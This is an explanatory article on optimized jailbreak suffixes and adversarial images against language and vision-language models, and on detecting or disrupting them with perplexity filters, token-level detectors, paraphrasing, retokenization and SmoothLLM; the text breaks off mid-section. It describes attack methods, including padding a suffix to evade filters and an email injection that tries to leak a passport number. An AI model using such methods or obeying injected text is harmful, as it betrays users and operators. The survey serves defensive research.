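# Detecting Optimized Text Suffixes and Adversarial Jailbreak Images

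## What are optimized text suffixes and adversarial jailbreak images?

Optimized text suffixes and adversarial jailbreak images are inputs that a computer search constructs to make an AI model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. An optimized suffix is text that an attacker appends to the request, and it usually looks like gibberish. An adversarial jailbreak image is a picture sent with the request, whose pixel values the search has adjusted, sometimes so slightly that it still looks like an ordinary photograph. Both are adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network misbehave. Researchers had studied adversarial examples for about a decade, mostly in programs that label images, before they used them against chatbots in 2023.

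The first chatbot jailbreaks were handwritten prompts that read like ordinary prose. People told the model to play a villain, for example, or claimed to be researchers who needed samples of forbidden answers. Optimized attacks use computing time instead of human ingenuity to search for text or images that work. The basic search does not favour results that resemble what a person would type or photograph, and most defences try to exploit this difference.

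### How a chat model reads text, and why it refuses

A language model reads text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. For Gemma 4, a family of models with openly downloadable weights, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to an input x is therefore a product:

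p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The negative logarithm of the product is a sum with one term per token. Each term is that token's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is high when the model gave the token a low probability. Attackers try to lower the NLL of the reply they want. The simplest text filter, which flags prompts with high perplexity, measures the NLL of the prompt they send.

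A chatbot's user writes only part of the input. The application adds a system prompt and special markers that show who is speaking, and the reply starts after the last marker. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this constrains an attacker, who can put anything in the user's message but cannot change the tokens right before the reply.

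A model trained on internet text learns to continue text plausibly, including abusive text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good answers (instruction tuning) and raise the probability of the kinds of answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4, for example, aim to prevent content such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. After such training, a model will most likely decline a plain request for bomb-making instructions.

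A model's refusal can be bypassed because it is only the most likely reply to a harmful request, and no separate rule inside the model enforces it. A compliant reply still has some probability, which depends on everything else in the input.

### How an image reaches the language model

A language model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images, needs vectors of the same length for a picture. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of what those vectors represent, describes the usual method, in which a vision encoder, itself a neural network, converts the image into a series of vectors and a learned projection maps each one into the space of the word vectors. The language model then processes the text and image vectors as one sequence.

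*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image and token sizes for Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4. The encoder cuts an 896 by 896 pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. The language model thus receives 256 "visual tokens" per image, each projected to the model's own vector length.

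The name "visual token" is a little misleading. A text token's vector must be a row of the embedding matrix, but a visual token's vector can be any vector the encoder can produce, and a small change to a pixel shifts it slightly. As the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes, VLMs commonly generate only text, and their developers leave visual tokens out of the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to predict them.

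Models differ in how they take in images. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder and projects raw patches of pixels straight into the language model's space. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, departs further from the common design. Its tokenizer replaces every block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 numbered codes, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The model therefore receives images much as it receives words, although the pixels fed to the tokenizer can still vary freely. The image attacks of 2023 targeted the more common kind of model, which uses continuous vectors.

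### Two searches for the same result

The image attacks came slightly earlier. In June 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues) showed that a single optimized image could make several open VLMs comply with a wide range of harmful instructions. The same month, Carlini and colleagues published their own image attack and reported the puzzling result that the automated text attacks available then mostly failed against a safety-tuned chatbot.

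They doubted that the attacks had failed because the chatbot was robust. To check, they used brute force to find working inputs for a small model, GPT-2, and then tested whether the published attacks could succeed on the same cases. The better of the two attacks still failed in nearly 90% of cases when it had no extra tokens to work with. A failed attack was therefore poor evidence that no successful input existed, and they conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models as well. The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published such a search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

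All of these attacks minimize the same kind of quantity, the NLL of a reply the attacker wants:

L = −log p(wanted reply | request with suffix or image)

These attacks differ in the reply they aim for. Because many different harmful answers would serve, Zou and colleagues optimized only for a reply that opens by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will continue. Carlini and colleagues relied on the same tendency but aimed for a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues optimized an image to raise the probability of a small set of derogatory sentences, without including any harmful request in the optimization. The image nevertheless made the models more willing to answer requests on unrelated subjects, including a request for help with a murder. The researchers had not expected such a broad effect.

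The larger difference is in how the two attacks search. Both use the gradient, which gives the direction in which L falls fastest as the input changes. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an image attack can follow the gradient directly. The standard method, projected gradient descent, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers L, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If the attacker wants the picture to stay close to an original, the program also brings any pixel that has changed too much back within a chosen limit, a step called projection. The limit is the perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under a bound of 16/255 a pixel that starts at 120 may end anywhere between 104 and 136. Qi and colleagues applied that bound to a photograph of a panda, and they also made images with no bound, starting from random noise.

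Text can't be changed in small steps, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG therefore uses the gradient only as a guide to which token replacements look promising. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it often mispredicts the effect of replacing a whole token. The program has to run the model on a sample of candidate replacements, keep the best one, and repeat. This is slower and clumsier than the image search.

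The same suffix or image can be reused across many requests. Zou and colleagues add up the losses for many requests and more than one model, then search for a single suffix that lowers the total. Suffixes they found this way on open models also worked on commercial chatbots of the time whose internals they had never seen, though success rates varied widely.

### What a defence does and what the attacker knows

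A defender can respond in two ways without retraining the model. Detection flags an input when some score crosses a threshold, but leaves the input unchanged. Preprocessing changes the input before it reaches the model, for example by having another model paraphrase the text or regenerate the picture, in the hope of removing the optimized pattern while keeping the meaning. For images, this is usually called purification. A detector's false alarms affect the people whose harmless inputs it flags, while preprocessing slightly degrades everyone's inputs. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore suggest combining them, so that only flagged prompts are paraphrased and a false alarm leads to a reworded prompt instead of a rejection.

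How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system. This includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs, and a gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Gray-box cases are common with VLMs because developers often build them from published parts, so an attacker may have the exact vision encoder but know nothing about the language model behind it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), tabulates 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and only 4 gray-box.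 The other 9 mix several levels.

Researchers differ on which level of attacker access a defence should have to withstand. Vassilev and colleagues value white-box tests because they show how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues call white-box robustness an aspirational goal for language models and argue for concentrating on gray-box attackers, who lack the weights of the model and of the detector. They observe that anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. This argument seems right about the model but is less convincing about the defence, since a company can keep its chatbot's weights secret while running a detector that outsiders can download or imitate. A suffix computed with full access to an open model may also work against a closed one, so a single label can cover two quite different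 levels of knowledge. A claim of robustness is more informative when it specifies the attacker's access to the model and to the defence separately.

### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. If an attacker submits 200 harmful requests and the model gives the harmful answer to 50 of them, the ASR is 25%. Studies differ in what they count as a success. Zou and colleagues count one when the model makes a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which can take human judgment to decide. Carlini and colleagues used a program that looked for toxic words, and it counted a reply in which the chatbot swore at the user and then said it was joking. The ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets per request. Against GPT-3.5, a commercial model of 2023, Zou and colleagues report an ASR of 47.4% with one suffix and 86.6%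 when a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked on it.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, which measures its harm to ordinary users. A detector that flags 30 of 1,000 harmless prompts has a false positive rate of 3%. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flags are false. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches every attack at a false positive rate of 1%. It will raise about 10,100 flags a day, and about 10,000 of them will be on harmless prompts.

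If a detector flags inputs that score above a threshold, raising the threshold can reduce false alarms but can also miss more attacks. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three attacks score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless prompts score 5, 2 and 1, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

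A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable in practice. For example, a detector that scores 95% of harmless inputs below every attack and the other 5% above every attack has an AUROC of 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate only a 1% false positive rate must set the threshold above most of that 5%, and therefore above every attack, so the detector catches nothing. When a study reports the detection rate at a low, stated false positive rate, that figure is more useful than AUROC.

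### Who has to be fooled

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who might use such an attack. One is a malicious user, who personally types the suffix or uploads the image to make the model produce something its developer forbids. This user doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone, so the image can look like static and the suffix can be gibberish, as long as the model answers.

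The other is a malicious third party, who plants the attack in material that an honest person's assistant will process. Their example is an assistant that reads and writes a user's email. A stranger's message could contain text or an image that hijacks the assistant, perhaps to make it forward private correspondence. The victim may well look at the message, so an image that resembles a holiday photograph is less likely to raise suspicion than a square of coloured noise. The attacker usually cannot choose what the victim will ask the assistant, so the planted text or image has to work alongside requests the attacker has not seen.

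The perturbation bound makes sense for this second situation. Researchers took it from work on image classifiers, which could give different labels to two pictures that looked identical to a person. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues see little value in such invisibility for attacks on language models, whose inputs nobody checks by eye, and they propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. Their argument is persuasive when the attacker is a malicious user, but less so for images that third parties send to people.

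Hiding an attack from a filter is different from hiding it from a person, because filters and people process inputs differently. A panda image altered by at most 16/255 per pixel may pass every human viewer and still carry statistical traces that a detector can measure. A suffix could have the statistics of ordinary English and still look strange to a reader at the end of a question. The bound on an image attack therefore indicates how well the attack might hide from people, but very little about how well it would hide from a detector. If researchers have tested a detector only on faintly altered photographs, they also have not tested it against malicious users, who are free to send images with no recognizable content.

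## How does a perplexity filter catch a gibberish suffix?

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable each incoming prompt is, and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. The filter needs no examples of attacks and no definition of a harmful request. It works against GCG suffixes because they are far less probable than most of what people type. In practice, the main difficulty is that a language model also rates some harmless prompts as improbable.

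### Negative log-likelihood and perplexity

A chatbot uses its next-token probabilities to choose what to write. A filter uses the same probabilities to score text that someone has already written. For a prompt of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the negative log-likelihood of the i-th token is

NLLᵢ = −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where log is the natural logarithm. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half has an NLL of about 0.7. At a probability of 1 in 20 the NLL is 3, and at 1 in 22,000 it is 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean:

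PPL(x) = exp( (NLL₁ + NLL₂ + … + NLLₙ) / n )

If the model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, the same as if each token were drawn from 20 equally likely options. Because perplexity is the exponential of the mean NLL, doubling the mean NLL squares the perplexity.

A single pass over the prompt gives the probabilities of all its tokens, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. The filter can use the model it protects or a different one. Jain and colleagues had each chatbot score its own prompts, while *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Different models give the same text different perplexities, so each model needs its own threshold.

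### Why the search ends on improbable text

GCG's loss does not include the suffix's NLL, so the search accepts a replacement token that makes the suffix less readable if it also makes the target reply more likely.

Fluent strings are also extremely rare among all possible strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Suppose we call a suffix fluent if its mean NLL is at most 3, which means the model gives it a probability of at least e⁻⁶⁰. The probabilities of all the suffixes add up to 1, so at most e⁶⁰ of them, about 10²⁶, can be that probable. So at most about one suffix in 10⁶⁸ is fluent, and a search that doesn't select for fluency has practically no chance of ending on one. Tokens drawn at random from the same vocabulary would have an average NLL of at least log 50,000, or about 10.8.

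*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), a study of attacks on groups of cooperating AI agents, reports perplexities for both plain-English requests and GCG prompts. The plain-English requests came from *AdvBench*, a list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG, and their perplexity ranged from about 6 to about 320. Most of the study's GCG prompts scored above 6,000.

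### Dilution and the windowed filter

Perplexity is calculated from the average NLL of all tokens, so enough ordinary text can hide a suffix. For example, if every ordinary token has an NLL of 3 and every suffix token an NLL of 10, a request of 20 ordinary tokens has a perplexity of exp(3), or about 20. Adding a 20-token suffix raises the mean NLL to 6.5 and the perplexity to about 665, which is easy to detect. But if the same suffix follows 200 ordinary tokens, the mean NLL is only 800/220, or about 3.64, and the perplexity is about 38, which is lower than that of many harmless prompts.

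*GhostPrompt* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models that optimizes a text suffix. A perplexity filter flagged almost all of the attack's prompts, but adding more ordinary text before the suffix lowered their perplexity and restored some of the attack's success.

A windowed filter avoids the problem by scoring short stretches of the prompt and keeping the worst score. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives a formula for a window of w tokens that slides along the prompt, which in the notation above is

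PPL_window(x) = the maximum over j of exp( (NLLⱼ + … + NLLⱼ₊w₋₁) / w )

In the example, a ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of exp(10), about 22,000, whether 20 or 200 ordinary tokens come before it. Jain and colleagues used a simpler version that cuts the prompt into consecutive chunks. A short suffix can be split between two chunks, which lowers the measured perplexity. If half of a ten-token suffix falls in one chunk and half in the next, each chunk has a perplexity of 665, whereas a sliding window would still reach 22,000.

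Windows also make a filter more sensitive to harmless oddities. Suppose a user's 100-token question contains a rare surname whose two tokens each have an NLL of 14. The perplexity of the whole question is about 25, but that of the ten-token window around the name is about 180. A long prompt has many windows, and any one of them can trigger the filter, so a windowed filter needs a higher threshold than one that averages over the whole prompt.

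### How many ordinary prompts the filter flags

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five open chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. For the whole-prompt filter, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so that none of these harmful requests would trigger the filter without a suffix. For the windowed filter, they used chunks of ten tokens and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any chunk in AdvBench. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of GCG prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other four models. The windowed filter let none through on any model.

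These suffixes were optimized without regard to the filter. The researchers also tried suffixes optimized for low perplexity, which are a harder test. The original suffixes succeeded on 96% of requests to Guanaco but only 12% of those to MPT-Chat and 4% of those to ChatGLM, so on the latter two models the filter mostly caught attempts that would have failed anyway.

To count false alarms, the researchers ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions for comparing chatbots. The shares of harmless prompts flagged were:

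| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

How the threshold was chosen probably explains much of this. AdvBench requests are short English commands that resemble one another, so the most improbable of them is a poor guide to the range of things people ask a chatbot. The threshold also depends on that single request, which may be why the false positive rate varies so much from model to model.

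At a false positive rate of 8.9%, almost every flag would be a false alarm. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack and the windowed filter catches every one. Among 100,000 prompts there are 100 attacks, all flagged, and 99,900 harmless prompts, of which the filter flags about 8,860. The share of flags that are right is

100 / (100 + 8,860) ≈ 1.1%

A moderator would read about 90 flagged prompts to find one attack. For even half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, nearly ninety times lower than in this experiment.

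Jain and colleagues concluded that one harmless query in ten was too many for a service to turn away. Besides using the filter to choose which prompts to paraphrase, they suggested using it to help identify malicious users. A weak signal can be enough for that, since a person who tries many suffixes will set off the filter repeatedly, while most other users will do so only occasionally.

### Adding the length of the prompt

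Alon and Kamfonas looked more closely at which harmless prompts cause false alarms. They measured the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven datasets, 1,407 prompts produced by GCG, and 79 handwritten jailbreaks. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. After Alon and Kamfonas discarded a few that still had the search's placeholder text as a suffix, all the remaining GCG prompts scored above 200. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

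The high-scoring harmless prompts were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing programming code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or words from other languages. A short prompt has few tokens to average over, and its opening tokens are hard to predict because the model has little or no context for them. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which proposes monitoring a prompt token by token instead, also lists technical documentation and specialist jargon as harmless text that can score high.

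A prompt with a GCG suffix can't be very short, because it contains both a request and the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Such a classifier can learn to flag a forty-token prompt with a perplexity of 3,000 but not a three-token prompt with the same perplexity.

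The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in prompts held back from training. With the handwritten jailbreaks left out, its F2 score, which weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, was 99.1%, compared with 91.6% for a simple threshold of 1,000. The classifier's scores imply that it raised at most a couple of false alarms on roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, a far lower rate than Jain and colleagues measured. But the test prompts came from the same seven datasets as the training prompts, and the GCG attacks all came from one pool of 67 harmful requests, so real conversations would be more varied.

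The attacks were also all short, which matters because a prompt's perplexity is an average over its tokens. On logarithmic scales, the GCG prompts lie along a sloping line, with shorter prompts at higher perplexity. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that reproduced the measurements, argues that this line results from averaging. The post simulates prompts by combining a request of about 14 tokens and a perplexity of 10 with a suffix of 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000. Weighting the two parts by length gives a combined perplexity of about 1,700, and varying the length of the request produces a line that closely matches the real data.

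The same arithmetic gives a perplexity of only about 55 if the request is 100 tokens long. The blog post reports that, in a more varied collection of GCG prompts, attacks approaching 1,000 tokens were hard to distinguish from the same requests without a suffix. The classifier's results on short prompts still stand, but the criticism suggests that the classifier had learned what a suffix looks like after a short request, and that an attacker with a longer request might evade it.

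The post proposes comparing each token's NLL with the entropy at that point, which is the average NLL of the next token under the model's own probabilities. Near the start of a sentence almost anything can follow, so entropy is high and a high NLL is weak evidence of a suffix. After "the United States of", the model gives one word nearly all the probability, so any other word has an NLL far above the entropy. In the GCG suffixes the author examined, NLL was often high even where entropy was low, so subtracting entropy from NLL separated suffix tokens from request tokens more clearly than NLL alone. The post reports no detection or false positive rates, so it doesn't show how well a filter based on this difference would perform.

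### Finding where the suffix begins

A detector that labels each token avoids dilution without a fixed window length. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes one that compares two explanations for each token. Either the token came from ordinary language, with a probability given by a language model, or it came from an attack. The detector treats attack tokens as drawn uniformly at random from the V printable tokens, so each has an NLL of log V. This is a convenient approximation, since real suffixes aren't random.

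Choosing the better explanation for each token separately worked poorly, because ordinary text contains rare tokens as well. Hu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for switching between the two labels. If cᵢ is 1 for a token labelled as part of an attack and 0 otherwise, the detector picks the labels that minimize

Σ [ (1 − cᵢ) NLLᵢ + cᵢ log V ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

The first sum measures how poorly the labels fit the tokens. The second adds λ each time neighbouring tokens have different labels, and the third raises or lowers the total for every token labelled as an attack.

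For example, suppose that λ is 20, the paper's default, and that log V is 8, which corresponds to about 3,000 equally likely tokens, and ignore the μ term. Labelling a 20-token suffix with NLLs of 10 as an attack improves the fit by 2 per token, or 40 in total. This exceeds the penalty of 20 for the one change of label where the suffix begins, so the detector labels the suffix as an attack. Labelling a rare surname with an NLL of 14 in the middle of a sentence improves the fit by 6, but it takes two changes of label, which add a penalty of 40, so the detector doesn't label the surname as an attack. Computing time grows linearly with the length of the prompt. A second version of the method gives the probability that each token belongs to an attack and the probability that the prompt contains one.

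Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without, and it classified all 214 correctly. It did so with each of eight language models, including a Llama 2 model and the smallest, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that is a hundredth the size and runs on an ordinary processor. Larger models were somewhat better at marking exactly which tokens belonged to the suffix. With the small model and default settings, the detector marked about 98% of all suffix tokens, and about 89% of the tokens it marked were suffix tokens. A service could use these marks to remove the suspicious passage or show it to a moderator instead of rejecting the prompt.

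The perfect score is weaker evidence about false alarms. The harmless-looking half of the test was plain English requests from the same source as the attacks, without the code, formulas and foreign words that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas's filter. Even for such easy prompts, no false alarms in 107 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. The switching penalty protects isolated rare words from being flagged, but a long passage of code, or of a language the scoring model predicts poorly, could still look like a run of attack tokens.

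### Perplexity filters in products and on real emails

Developers can already install such a filter. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a check that uses a large version of GPT-2 to score the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. The check catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts at a false positive rate of 0.04%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 70% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks, compared with 1% for the windowed filter of Jain and colleagues.

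NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 prompts, so the detection rate follows from the choice of threshold and doesn't predict performance on new attacks. NVIDIA also warns in its documentation of significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English, which would make the check unsuitable for a coding assistant.

Another check in the toolkit divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. It picks out long, fluent prompts, which handwritten jailbreaks tend to be, but would miss a typical GCG prompt. It detects 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flags 7.4% of the other prompts.

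*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests a perplexity filter under conditions closer to real use. A user asks Gemini to handle an email containing an attacker's text, which tries to make Gemini send the attacker the user's passport number. The filter scores only the retrieved email, since the attacker controls nothing else. One attack, a beam search, appends seemingly random tokens to its instructions, much like a GCG suffix.

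With the threshold set for a false positive rate of about 1% on harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the beam-search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues achieved near-perfect detection, but they let their filters flag 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. Of the several window sizes compared, 20 tokens worked best, detecting 81% of attacks with no false positives, or 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

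Shi and colleagues consider even a 1% false alarm rate high. At that rate, with 75% detection and again assuming one attack per thousand, only about 7% of flags would be correct. They also doubt that any single threshold and window size will suit every subject, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Emails often contain web addresses, and an assistant that reads documents will have to process all three. An operator could set separate thresholds for different kinds of text, but the software would first have to identify the kind of text, and an attacker might disguise a suffix as code.

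The team's other two methods produced attacks in natural language, and the filter detected none of them. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier likewise caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, and a perplexity filter made no detections in 3,000 trials. They deliberately chose fluent prompts, so the result mostly confirms known limits of the method. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, and a harmful request in ordinary English is not unusually worded.

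## Why do paraphrasing and retokenization disrupt suffixes?

A gibberish suffix works only as a particular sequence of tokens, while an ordinary request keeps much the same meaning when reworded. A defender can therefore paraphrase or retokenize every prompt without first detecting an attack. This will usually stop the suffix from working but leave the request intelligible, so the model responds roughly as it would to the request alone. The defence restores the model's own refusals but adds none for requests the model would have complied with anyway.

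### How fragile the suffixes are

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, measured how fragile GCG suffixes are. Their unmodified suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. They then changed randomly chosen characters, only in the suffixes. With some kinds of edit, changing a tenth of the suffix's characters reduced the attack success rate to below 1%.

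Paraphrasing and retokenization probably disrupt suffixes partly because of how GCG searches for them. It keeps a replacement token if the loss falls for that exact suffix, without testing whether similar suffixes would also work, so the search doesn't favour suffixes that still work after a typing error.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how suffixes affect attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They worked mainly with a small version of Gemma 2. Blocking attention from the suffix to the markers just before the reply made nearly all of the successful jailbreaks fail. Copying the attention outputs at those markers from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The suffixes influenced those markers about 1.5 times as much as other kinds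 of added text did, and the harmful request had very little influence left there.

An attack that depends on unusually strong influence at a few positions could well be easy to disrupt, since different tokens would send different information to those positions. But these experiments blocked and copied attention rather than editing the suffixes, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

### Paraphrasing by a second model

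The most thorough way to alter a prompt is to have another language model reword it. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this and passed only its paraphrase to the chatbot. The paraphrase usually restated the harmful request clearly and left out the suffix.

On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain harmful requests with no suffix. No attack that had previously failed began to succeed. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the plain-request rate of 31%. On Alpaca, it fell only from 96% to 88%, but Alpaca rarely refused even without a suffix, complying with 95% of plain requests. This small drop came from the paraphraser, GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned its refusal instead. An attack may therefore have to get past the safety training of both the paraphraser and the target model.

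Paraphrasing made the chatbots' ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. One cause was that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues expect larger losses when a prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate. Paraphrasing could also hurt any task that depends on exact wording, such as proofreading a paragraph or finding a bug in code. An attacker with white-box access can also target the paraphraser itself, which Jain and colleagues confirmed using Llama 2 as the paraphraser.

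A more recent test suggests that the results can depend heavily on the model and the scoring. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) had two models each paraphrase the prompts it was given, which were role-play jailbreaks and encoded requests without optimized suffixes. The ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral. With 20 prompts per model, the rise amounts to two extra successes, which could easily be chance. The fall on Llama 3.1 is also less impressive than it looks, because the scoring program counted refusals written with curly apostrophes as successes, and in the study's larger set of prompts this happened most often with Llama 3.1. Paraphrasing also raised the average time per prompt on Mistral from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds.

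### Retokenization

Retokenization is gentler than paraphrasing because it keeps every character and changes only how the tokenizer splits the text. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens. BPE-dropout skips each merge with a set probability, called the dropout rate, so the tokens can vary. The word "studying", normally one token, may then become "study" and "ing". Raising the rate from 0 to 1 takes the text from its usual tokens to single characters or bytes.

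These defenses assume that an optimized suffix depends on its exact tokens and that an ordinary sentence does not. Models handle ordinary text well even when it is split into tokens in ways they almost never see in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that stronger models tend to do this better, and that the ability appears with instruction tuning. Models without that tuning also understood the meaning, but they treated the split words as misspellings and imitated them, and their output turned into nonsense.

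Jain and colleagues tested dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.8 and found 0.4 the most effective on Vicuna and Guanaco. The ASRs at that rate were:

| Model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, retokenized | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Retokenization is a much weaker defence than paraphrasing. On Vicuna, about half of the attacks still succeeded after retokenization, compared with one in twenty after paraphrasing. This makes sense because a paraphrase usually drops the suffix, while retokenization still gives the model all of its text. We can learn little about either defence from Falcon, because it complied with 78% of plain requests, and the suffix, which the researchers had optimized on the other two models, did not make it more compliant.

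The last two columns also show that retokenization nearly doubled Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests, and that at higher dropout rates Guanaco complied about equally often with and without the suffix. Jain and colleagues concluded that the models had learned in safety training to refuse harmful requests in their normal tokens, and that they refused less reliably when the same words were split differently. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) note in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that people have exploited this to bypass safety training, using an unusual tokenization and no suffix.

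In 2023, Jain and colleagues suggested using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that models learn to refuse retokenized requests too. Wolf and colleagues tried a related idea, training models from three families to respond consistently however a prompt is split into tokens. The models became more robust to adversarial tokenization but lost some accuracy on benchmarks. Only some versions of the training objective helped against other attacks.

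Retokenization also worsens the models' answers to harmless prompts. AlpacaEval's win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. At a dropout rate of 0.4, it fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Retokenization splits prompts into more tokens, so they take up more of the context window.

To test an adaptive attack, the researchers optimized suffixes made only of separate characters, which BPE-dropout cannot split further. With dropout on, these suffixes did no better than the original ones on Vicuna or Guanaco. On Vicuna they succeeded 11% of the time, the same rate as with no suffix. Limiting the search to separate characters seems to have weakened the attack more than avoiding further splits helped it.

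### Random edits and a majority vote

SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues built on their fragility result, changes the characters themselves. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q percent of the characters in each, by inserting characters, replacing scattered ones or overwriting one continuous stretch. It edits the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know where a suffix might be. The model answers every copy, and a judge, which can be a list of phrases or another model, classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns an answer that isn't a jailbreak.

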